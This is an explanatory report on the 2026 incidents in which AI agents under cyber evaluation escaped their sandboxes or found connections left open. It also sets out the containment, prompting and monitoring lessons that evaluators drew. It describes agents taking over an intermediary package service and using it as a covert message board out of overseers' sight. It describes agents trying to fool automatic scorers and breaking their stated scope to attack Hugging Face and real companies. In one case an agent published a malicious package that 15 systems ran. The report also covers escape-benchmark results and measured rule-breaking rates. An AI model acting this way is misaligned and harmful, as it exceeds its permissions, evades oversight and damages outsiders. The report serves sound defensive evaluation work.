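AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It was also unclear whether models needed explicit instructions to leave real people alone, since developers train them to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its scope, which added to the pressure.

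The evidence for the earlier judgement was weak. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these evaluations as they ran, so the lack of known incidents did not prove that none had happened. In August, it was auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except cyber ranges, even though these were the tests in which it told agents to attack and switched off the filters against hacking.

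Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without restricting their network access, but not that they then attacked real targets. AISI describes such settings as common practice in tests of advanced models, which makes the decision less unusual but does not answer his criticism. Hyrax, a company blog, quotes AISI's technical report as concluding that internet access controls "would likely have prevented these events". Hyrax considers this correct but incomplete, since an agent that can edit a company's code can cause harm without internet access if other systems later run that code. Evaluators therefore also need to be careful with any files they take out of a sealed environment.

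DETER's division of limits helps to explain what went wrong. The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack, which looks like a limit set by the experimenter. The testbed's operators could rely on it only if it restricted the agent as firmly as altered code restricts a worm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how well such information restrained Mythos 5. They recreated the incident with simulated responses and added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's running summary of its work, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

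The explicit prohibition stopped 22 of the 25 attacks, but the other three got through, so evaluators cannot treat the instruction as a barrier. The prohibition might have worked better in the agent's original instructions, where evaluators would normally put it. DETER's reasoning implies that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and AISI (2026) draws this conclusion in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

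AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It promised to build fine-grained network controls into its ranges and to require a justification for internet access, which had been on by default. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made these changes, had also changed its monitoring and test design, and could resume most of its evaluations. Anthropic confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

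Developers and governments also became more cautious. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it assesses outside evaluators' requests for internet access. In October it ended internet access for its own most advanced models during training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November, recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its network access and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. American agencies gave companies similar advice in October, including to search test environments for unauthorised communication channels that agents could use to leave notes for each other, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*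 (2026).

### Partial access

Evaluators can choose an arrangement between a sealed range and an open internet connection. Other researchers have used several, and each preserves some of what an attacker does online.

| Arrangement | Keeps | Loses | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved destinations | Current content from selected sites | Everything not on the list | Misuse of the approved sites |
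| Local package mirror | Real software, ready to install | New releases and most written information | None through the mirror, if it has no connection |
| Recorded web pages | Reading and, with a search tool, searching | Logging in, posting, pages nobody recorded | None, if nothing else is connected |
| Artificial internet | Sending, logging in and attacking as well as reading | Most of the web, current content and real people | None while the seal holds |
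| Internet simulated by a model | Plausible replies to unforeseen actions | Accuracy, and sometimes the agent's belief | None, if the simulator has no connection |

The easiest restriction to set up is a filter that blocks every site except those the evaluators have approved. This prevents random attacks on strangers' websites, but evaluators would often approve GitHub because it hosts a lot of security software. Much of the worst behaviour in AISI's tests took place on GitHub, so filtering by site name would have done little to stop it.

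A stricter filter limits what the agent can ask a site to do. OpenAI's documentation for the cloud version of its coding tool Codex describes a setting that permits requests to fetch information and blocks those meant to send or change something. Operators can combine it with a list of approved sites. Opening accounts and posting messages normally requires sending data, so such a rule would have obstructed much of what AISI's agents did. It would also block some legitimate services that require sending data, including many search forms. A request to read something can have effects too, as GQ's operators learned from an exchange that looked harmless.

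A local package mirror is a copy of a software registry that the evaluators load before the test. The agent can install real tools from it at normal speed but has no path to the registry itself. By contrast, the intermediary server in OpenAI's July incident had its own outside connection. A complete mirror needs a lot of storage, and a partial one includes only what the evaluators expected the agent to need. They can reduce this problem by starting with a small selection, checking the logs for failed installations and adding what was missing, much as GQ's operators developed their rules. The agent still lacks manuals, discussions and reports of new flaws unless the evaluators copy those too.

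Recorded web pages can fill part of that gap. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent's research skills by having it search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the live web. Because the collection stays the same, results are easier to repeat. Evaluators can also leave out any page that gives away an answer.

The agent needs a substitute for the search engine too, and the choice can change the score considerably. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions correctly with one search tool and 70.1% with a better one. An evaluator who saw only the first figure might blame the model for a weakness in the search tool. A collection of documents also suits research questions better than hacking, because an attacker often has to log in, fill in a form or search on a site that nobody thought to record.

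Artificial internets allow such actions without involving anyone outside. Organisers of military exercises need them so that the networks participants attack and defend appear to be online. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US Defense Department funds, has published two programs for building them. TopGen lets a single computer answer as if it were many websites, mail servers and address directories, using pages copied from real sites. GreyBox imitates the network between them, so a participant who traces the route to a website sees believable intermediate stops. An agent in such a network could send an email or attack a web server and affect only machines that belong to the exercise.

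The main weakness of an artificial internet is how little it contains. An agent that looks for an obscure tool or a recent report will probably find nothing, and copied sites don't change after they are copied. A search that fails for these reasons lowers the agent's score, just as having no connection would. No one reads the emails the agent sends unless a person or a model plays the recipient.

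Artificial traffic can also differ from real traffic in ways that its builders miss. In 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated an air force base's network and its connection to the internet so that researchers could test programs for detecting attacks. Mahoney and Chan (2003) found that in the simulated data, a counter in each packet, which drops by one at every router along the way, had certain values only in hostile traffic. A detection program could therefore score well by checking this counter and still be useless on a real network. An AI agent could use similar quirks in a simulation to find its target or to conclude that the network is fake.

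A language model can simulate the internet during a test. Järviniemi and colleagues did this when they recreated the July incident. A simulator without internet access produced the reply to every command, drawing on the original records, so Mythos 5 could repeat its attack on the maintainer without contacting anyone. The builders did not have to predict which pages the agent would visit. As *EnvSimBench* showed, such a simulator may get the effects of a command wrong, so it is better suited to testing whether an agent will attempt an attack than whether the attack would technically work.

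For that purpose, however, the agent has to find the simulation convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They are working to make the simulator more realistic. It matters less if the agent recognises the simulation in a capability test, because the evaluators have ordered the attack and mostly need the software to respond correctly.

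Evaluators can combine these arrangements according to the claim they want to make. To learn whether an agent can attack an unfamiliar company, they might use a package mirror, recorded manuals and a few artificial websites. If the agent failed, they would have to report that it failed under those conditions, as Rossow and colleagues recommended for malware. To show that an agent can find and use information published this morning, they would need at least some live content, and therefore a guarded internet connection.

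An artificial internet that uses the names of real websites can lead to attacks on those websites if someone mistakenly connects the range to the real internet. An attack on a copy of a bank's website goes to the exercise's own server while the range is sealed, but after such a mistake the same command, sent to the same name, may reach the real bank.

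## Sealing the environment and checking the seal

Evaluators who decide to test an agent without internet access still have to make sure it has none. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's barrier failed, while Irregular's tests lacked a barrier that the evaluators believed was there. A check that catches one of these problems can easily miss the other.

### What each layer is meant to stop

Evaluators first limit an agent by choosing its tools. A model that can only write text, for example, cannot run a program. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the institute's open-source evaluation software, Inspect, handles the model's tool calls in its main program but usually runs commands and code in a separate sandbox. The sandbox restricts only what happens inside it, so an agent whose web search tool runs in the main program can read the internet even if its sandbox has no connection.

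Host isolation is meant to stop the agent's commands from affecting the computer they run on. Containers are a common way to do this, but they share the host's kernel, which is a weak point. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) says that the largest AI providers typically use a stronger barrier, such as a small virtual machine, while many open-source agent tools use ordinary containers for speed and compatibility. It cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which generally does not consider ordinary containers a strong enough security boundary on their own. The centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with containers inside it to remove network access and privileges that a program does not need.

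Network isolation determines which systems the agent's machine can contact. Even with direct internet access blocked, the machine may still reach internal services that have their own outside connections, and an agent that takes control of such a service can use those connections.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that a system accepts as proof of identity. An agent with a valid key can get into a system without finding a security flaw, so evaluators have to keep keys away from it or limit what each key permits. The model's key is easy to overlook. If the software that drives the agent runs inside the sandbox, it needs both a connection to the model and the model's key. Inspect calls the model from outside and sends only the resulting commands into the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need the connection or the key.

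In August 2025, AISI published a protocol to help evaluators choose how to isolate each test. It classifies isolation separately by tools, host and network, so a test can be strict about one and relaxed about another. For example, an agent that only searches the web needs a connection but doesn't need to run code, while an agent that repairs a program has to run code but may not need a connection once its software is installed. An agent attacking a cyber range runs hostile code by design, which is a reason to be strict about both host and network. AISI's own tests of July 2026 were strict about the host but not about the network.

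### Measuring escapes inside a second sandbox

Agents have been probing the limits of their test environments for some time. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1 model, while working on a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, found a control service that the evaluators had misconfigured on the host and used it to read protected files. Deliberately measuring an agent's ability to escape its sandbox is awkward, because a successful test leaves the agent outside it.

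SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues built at AISI and the University of Oxford, solves this by putting the sandbox under test inside another one. The agent issues commands in a container, the container runs in a virtual machine, and the flag is a file in the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent that reads the file has escaped from the container but is still confined to the virtual machine. The Inspect program that controls the test runs outside both.

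The benchmark has 18 scenarios, each with a known type of weakness. Eight concern the software that starts and runs containers, six concern the kernel, and four concern the software that manages groups of containers. Some weaknesses are simple configuration mistakes, while others are documented flaws that take several steps to exploit. Security experts rated the scenarios on five difficulty levels by how long a professional would need, from under half an hour for the two easiest levels to an hour or two for the hardest. AISI also keeps a private set of scenarios for its own tests.

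The instructions tell the agent that it is in a container and should get out, but not which weakness the container has. Nobody monitors or interrupts the agent. Like other capability tests, the benchmark doesn't show whether an agent would try to escape unprompted.

In the original tests, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their attempts. Each succeeded 40% of the time at the middle level of difficulty and never at the two highest. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, escaped 18% of the time. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so it is cheap to try again after a failure. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* summarised these results in March 2026 and reported that no model had solved the hardest scenarios.

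That finding was out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues gave newer models five attempts at each of 18 scenarios, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
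| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the agent had crashed its own sandbox and could no longer issue commands. These crashes usually came early in an attempt. Marchand and colleagues count them as failures because a crash in real use would end the attempt and attract attention. But they are weak evidence that any scenario was too difficult for the model, since none of them shows it running out of ideas. They also suggest that evaluators shouldn't dismiss an unexplained crash as a technical fault.

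Because the builders put a weakness in every scenario, the results show that a capable agent will probably find a known weakness if one remains. They do not show that agents can escape from a carefully configured container with up-to-date software. However, it is easy to leave a weakness by mistake. During development, models found four unintended routes to the flag, two of which depended on default login details still active in the virtual machine. Even though they were designing an escape test, the builders discovered these mistakes only by reading the records of successful runs.

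Marchand and colleagues excluded escapes from virtual machines, the outer barrier in their setup, so even a perfect score does not show whether the virtual machine would contain an agent. They also used only documented flaws, which evaluators can fix by installing updates. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used flaws that the software's maker did not know about.

### The package service at OpenAI

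OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own container and no direct internet connection. But many research tasks require extra software, so OpenAI kept an internal package service, the intermediary server through which the agents later escaped. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it chose this arrangement to reduce direct contact with outside systems and make installation more reliable.

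This design relied on agents in separate containers being unable to influence each other. But the agents shared a package service, where they could upload files as well as download them, and many used the same credential. In May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get and left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. The shared credential permitted this, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that the notes changed the behavior of the agents that received them. He compares this to a worm, a program that spreads by getting each infected machine to pass it on.

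OpenAI had also expected the service only to bring packages in, but by 26 May agents had found a flaw that let them contact outside systems through it. In other training tasks, OpenAI allowed controlled access to web pages through a second service, which agents used on 26 May to publish material on Hugging Face. At the end of June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service, and on 4 July their heavy use made it unavailable.

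OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new tasks and blocked the weak points it had found. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. But the rebuilt service still had an outside connection and other flaws. Less than two days after it came online, agents had used it to reach a public website. They also found a new way to leave each other messages.

On 9 July, one agent took full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through the package service. The barrier between the container and the virtual machine had failed, and the block on direct connections worked but did not contain the agent, because the package service gave it an indirect route.

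Unsolvable tasks seem to have given the agents a reason to look for such routes. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. The 198 tasks that no model has ever answered correctly make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for the evaluation organisation METR, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

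The agents found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had exposed online, and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. By 13 July they had run their own commands in 41 worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also obtained credentials for its cloud services, private network and internal messaging, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers. OpenAI found that agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, including one for storing data and one for relaying traffic.

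Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 19 July, some of them took administrator control of a group of its servers and created entry points that could have exposed part of the infrastructure to the internet. This activity triggered the alert that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion, three days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

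OpenAI then removed the package service from this research environment. It moved the agents' work into small virtual machines and at first blocked all outbound access. Under the new design, high-risk tasks run behind two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the whole group of servers. Neither an agent nor a service it has taken over should be able to change those barriers. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing other supporting services that could offer a way around them, and developing tools that use its own models to search for weaknesses.

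The aim is that no single failure lets an agent out. Two barriers that each fail in 1% of cases would both fail in 0.01% of cases if their failures were independent. In July they were not, because the package service bypassed the other controls. The new design still has one exception that needs watching, which is that high-risk tasks may use a service that supplies stored internet content if they need it. OpenAI once gave its package service a similar role, so the added barriers matter most if the stored-content service has a flaw.

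### The missing barrier in Irregular's tests

The configuration mistake that left Irregular's tests online affected several developers. OpenAI says its models, like Anthropic's, were told they had no internet access. Meta also blames a misconfiguration by Irregular for an attack by one of its models, though it has released little about the model's instructions or actions. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* quotes the company's promise of a full retrospective once it has all the facts.

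Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 after searching 141,006 evaluation runs. That search missed a group of runs that had also been online. Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August, while collecting records for METR's ongoing independent investigation.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
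| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped on realising that it was real |

The attacks by Opus 4.7 began with the fictional company name that matched a real domain. Irregular designed the scenario to test whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the test network. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Irregular says it normally checks that an invented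 name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but missed this little-known domain.

A better name would not have prevented the Mythos 5 incident. The fictional company's setup instructions listed a package for employees to install that did not exist, and the agent published one under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In a sealed range the package could have affected only simulated employees, but on PyPI it was available to anyone for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it, including a security company's automatic scanner, and the agent used credentials from the scanner to get into more of that company's systems.

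These attacks were rare and hard to find afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 records would have had about a 4% chance of including one of the six. A connection test doesn't require finding one of these runs, because the connection was open whether or not an agent used it. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Anthropic used Claude to review. It found no other case as serious.

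Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It has since concluded that the models also reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems they attacked were real. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

Google had a similar incident, which it did not disclose until September. According to Willison's account of a Wall Street Journal report, Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. Google had known since July but didn't think it needed to disclose the incident publicly, because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

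### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular has maintained that the incidents were not sandbox escapes. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson called the known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Asked whether other clients had been affected, the spokesperson declined to give details because the investigation was still under way.

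Later in August, Irregular published its own account, which drew more criticism. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that Irregular never says in the post how many incidents there were. Irregular wrote that the public disclosures concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward replies that several incidents can share a cause and still be separate. He also notes that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the domain's obscurity, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after the test is built. One of Irregular's proposed remedies, checking names again before each run, would fix only the last of these.

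Anthropic's disclosures support part of this criticism. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The open connection may have had one cause, but the matching name explains only some of the attacks.

Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about its findings, but its post addresses some of the complaints. In it, Irregular says it waited for its customers to make their own disclosures, the problem was fixed before the first disclosure, and the affected parties had been notified. The Record had faulted Irregular for not mentioning such notifications. Irregular also argues that the attacks were hard to spot because ordinary monitoring tools flag much of what an agent is meant to do in a hacking test. This helps explain why the attacks went unnoticed, but it does not explain why the environment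 was online.

Outside experts disagree about how far the case reflects the state of the field. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counts keeping models offline among the "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, says that following every existing best practice may no longer be enough. Fredrikson's point applies better to OpenAI's case than to Irregular's, where following an existing practice would have been enough.

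### Which checks address which failure

OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, while Irregular's agents met none and used basic attack methods, such as guessing weak passwords. The Irregular incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether models can defeat a sandbox, and the OpenAI breach provides little about how often evaluators misconfigure one. The published checks also differ in whether they test if a model can defeat the sandbox or if evaluators have misconfigured it.

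Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model, and the key for that connection should be kept outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends running this test offline and ideally inside a second sandbox, the design SandboxEscapeBench uses.

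| Published check | A barrier that breaks, as at OpenAI | A barrier that is missing, as at Irregular | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the connections before each evaluation | May miss it, since direct connections were already blocked | Would have revealed the problem | Little, unless the check delays urgent tests |
| Have the model try to escape | Might find the flaw, given enough attempts | Would probably reveal the open connection | Computing time and close supervision |
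| Remove or isolate shared services | Closes the route that the agents used | No effect on a direct connection | Agents cannot install software on demand |
| Add independent network barriers | One flaw is no longer enough | Helps if only one barrier is misconfigured | More to build, and more restrictions on legitimate work |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Removes a reason to look for a way out | Same | Hard to do for tasks with no known solution |
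| Compare invented names with real ones | No effect | Would have prevented the attack on the matching domain | Repeated work, as people keep registering new domains |

OpenAI's environment would probably have passed a simple connection test. If an evaluator had tried to open a public website from inside a container, the network controls would have blocked the attempt, just as they blocked the agent on 9 July. The evaluator would have had to test every internal service the container could reach and look for flaws nobody had yet described.

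An escape test comes closer to this, but it can miss a rare success. Suppose an agent escapes in one of every 1,000 runs. A rehearsal of 20 runs would have about a 98% chance of finding no escape, while an evaluation of 10,000 runs would almost certainly include one. Anthropic recommends long rehearsals for this reason. Even a long rehearsal may be misleading if its agents work alone, because OpenAI's agents made progress partly by sharing what they had learned.

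Checking that each task can be solved would have helped in both cases. ExploitGym included unsolved tasks, and two of Anthropic's incidents began when an agent could not reach its intended target and looked elsewhere. This check works better for tasks with planted flaws than for tests on real software, such as those in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite. Evaluators who dropped every task without a known solution would lose some of the most realistic ones.

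### What a better seal costs

The most obvious drawback of removing the package service is the loss of convenience, which is why OpenAI kept it. Without the service, an agent has only the software that evaluators installed in advance. Irregular has accepted a similar loss. It has argued for controlled internet access, but according to Semafor, it cut off access entirely until it has a new process for containing models.

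Stricter containment has also delayed research. OpenAI said in July that it was introducing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It stopped running ExploitGym, shut down the family of experimental models that had driven the attack, and did not automatically let even lower-risk cyber tests restart. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

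These pauses matter because developers use the tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations across several models. Checking a configuration can fit into that time, but a long, supervised escape test is harder to fit in unless the developer provides the model earlier.

Anthropic's own checks suggest that sealing and checking the environment is worthwhile and needs to be done more than once. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests that used its sandbox software, it found that models had taken advantage of various configuration mistakes, but no model had compromised systems outside the sandbox.

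An environment needs continued checking even after it passes. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear through human error or through several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks, so it plans to keep attacking its own research environments with AI agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Irregular says that existing safeguards, properly applied, could have prevented most incidents like its own, but that this may stop being true as models improve.

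## Writing the task, watching the run and stopping it

Even good containment can fail once an agent starts work, as OpenAI's package service did. Evaluators therefore also depend on the instructions they give the agent and on noticing trouble in time to stop the run. In 2026 both safeguards failed, and some evaluators made matters worse by setting tasks that the agents could not complete.

### What evaluators told the agents

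Evaluators normally state the scope of a test in the prompt. AISI's July 2026 prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but set no rules for using the internet. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that the prompt did not explicitly prohibit social engineering (manipulating people into helping with an attack). The prompts in Irregular's tests of Claude described a simulation without internet access and, as Anthropic acknowledges, put no limits on where the model could look for the flag. OpenAI describes the standing instructions it uses when evaluating research models as lightweight and generic.

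Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained the scope. It now asks testers to list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." An instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat whatever it finds online as part of the simulation.

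Some evidence suggests that better instructions help. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary results, the rate fell by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and software of the coding tool Codex instead of a typical research prompt. OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed. About 700 agents joined the attack, so a 99% reduction would still have left about seven.

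Instructions can also become less effective as an agent works. In an assessment of its four incidents, Anthropic (2026) replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of the replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn. This fell to 55% with one turn in between and 40% with three. The model never stopped without a reminder. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so a single statement at the beginning might have had little effect by the end. However, the replays started when the attack was already under way, and an agent that knew its limits from the start might not have begun one.

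Agents also break rules they have been given. Each of AISI's cyber capability tasks has a defined scope and a set of rules, but every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to get around them. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview (37 of 475 runs) to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

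### Whether written limits make a test artificial

Including a list of forbidden systems in the prompt may seem to make the test less realistic, because criminals don't work from one. Stating the scope can also make the test easier. An agent that receives the addresses of the target networks doesn't have to find them, and an agent that learns a server is out of scope doesn't have to investigate it.

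Professional security testers face the same objection and work under written limits anyway. Before attacking a client's systems, they agree with the client on rules of engagement, which typically list the permitted targets, the forbidden methods and a contact in case anything breaks. Clients still accept the results as evidence of what a criminal could do, because the testers are free to attack the agreed targets much as a criminal would.

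Some limits on an agent reduce realism more than others. A rule against touching systems outside a self-contained range reduces it little, because the agent can still attack the range itself. A ban on social engineering reduces it more, because deceiving employees is a common way into a company. To include social engineering, evaluators would have to provide simulated employees and make clear that the agent may deceive only them.

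Explicit limits have a larger effect on tests of what an agent would choose to do. If evaluators forbid an action, they learn whether the agent obeys the prohibition, but not whether it would have held back without one. That may be a good reason to leave the prohibition out, provided the environment itself keeps the agent away from real people.

### Tasks with no permitted solution

OpenAI and AISI both name impossible tasks among the causes of their incidents. OpenAI says these combined with very persistent models and messages from other agents. At AISI, according to Chaos Labs, a configuration error in several runs marked the intended entry point as out of scope. Agents in those runs could either obey the prompt and fail, or look for a way in that the evaluators had not intended. AISI cautions that this doesn't fully explain the incidents, because some agents went out of scope even when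 they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

In another case from AISI's study of cheating, a misconfiguration had again made a task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

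Impossible tasks distort the score even if the agent behaves well. If the 198 unsolved tasks among ExploitGym's 898 are all impossible, an honest agent can score at most 78%, and anything higher is evidence of cheating. An agent that honestly scored 70% would have solved about 90% of the solvable tasks, but would appear to have considerable room for improvement.

Sealing an environment can make a task impossible. On 8 May 2026, during training at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. After a long search for another solution, it tried to break into the package service to get a connection, and failed. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. Evaluators who cut off a connection therefore need to recheck every task written for an environment that had that connection.

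Checking for a solution is easiest when the designers planted it. SpecterOps builds its scenarios around known completion paths, which a person or a script can follow before any agent starts. ExploitGym is harder to check because it uses real flaws, and Wijk and colleagues point out that determining whether such a flaw can be exploited is not always trivial. OpenAI identified the 198 doubtful tasks by reviewing many attempts by different models. These attempts are weaker evidence than a known solution, because a task that no model has solved yet may be difficult rather than impossible. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, solved sandbox escape scenarios that no earlier model had solved.

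A known solution doesn't show that an agent can solve the task within the rules if the prompt forbids that solution. A script that replayed the solution to AISI's range could have reached the flag through the entry point that the prompt prohibited, since the script runs without the prompt. Targets can also go offline after the check, and Anthropic warns that agents then often look for other ways to finish. AISI has promised additional checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

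Impossible tasks are useful for testing how an agent reacts to them. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured CTF whose only solution is outside the stated scope. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

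### How long each breach went unseen

| Organisation | First known unauthorised activity outside | First internal warning | Related tests stopped | Time from first activity to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 28 July | Up to three days |
| OpenAI | 13 May | Late May | 20 July, after an interruption early that month | Nearly ten weeks |
| Anthropic | January | None before its own review in July | 23 July | About six months |

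AISI found its problem soonest, partly through luck. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and AISI's general security monitoring detected the traffic. If the agent hadn't used Tor, its activity might have continued for longer. Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes of the alert and contained it within about an hour.

On 13 May, an OpenAI agent that was allowed to use the web used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face key to look for a file. OpenAI had several warnings after that. Around 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the package service, an internal team noticed some of their messages and forbidden connections. On 27 June, a security tool reported scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call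 staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to discover the takeover of the package service. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July with a rebuilt version, but incident response leaders did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. Four days later, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack.

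Anthropic had no alert and began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the same day and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The January incident came to light only in August. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything, although PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package within about an hour. Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

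Better detection would have helped Anthropic most, and would have shortened AISI's incident. OpenAI had detected enough by the end of June, but it needed a stricter rule for when to stop.

### Control teams and automatic monitors

Human cyber exercises usually have a control team, often called the white cell, that is separate from the attackers and defenders. It knows the whole scenario, enforces the rules and can halt play if an attack threatens a real system. Players who are unsure whether a machine is part of the exercise can ask the control team before touching it.

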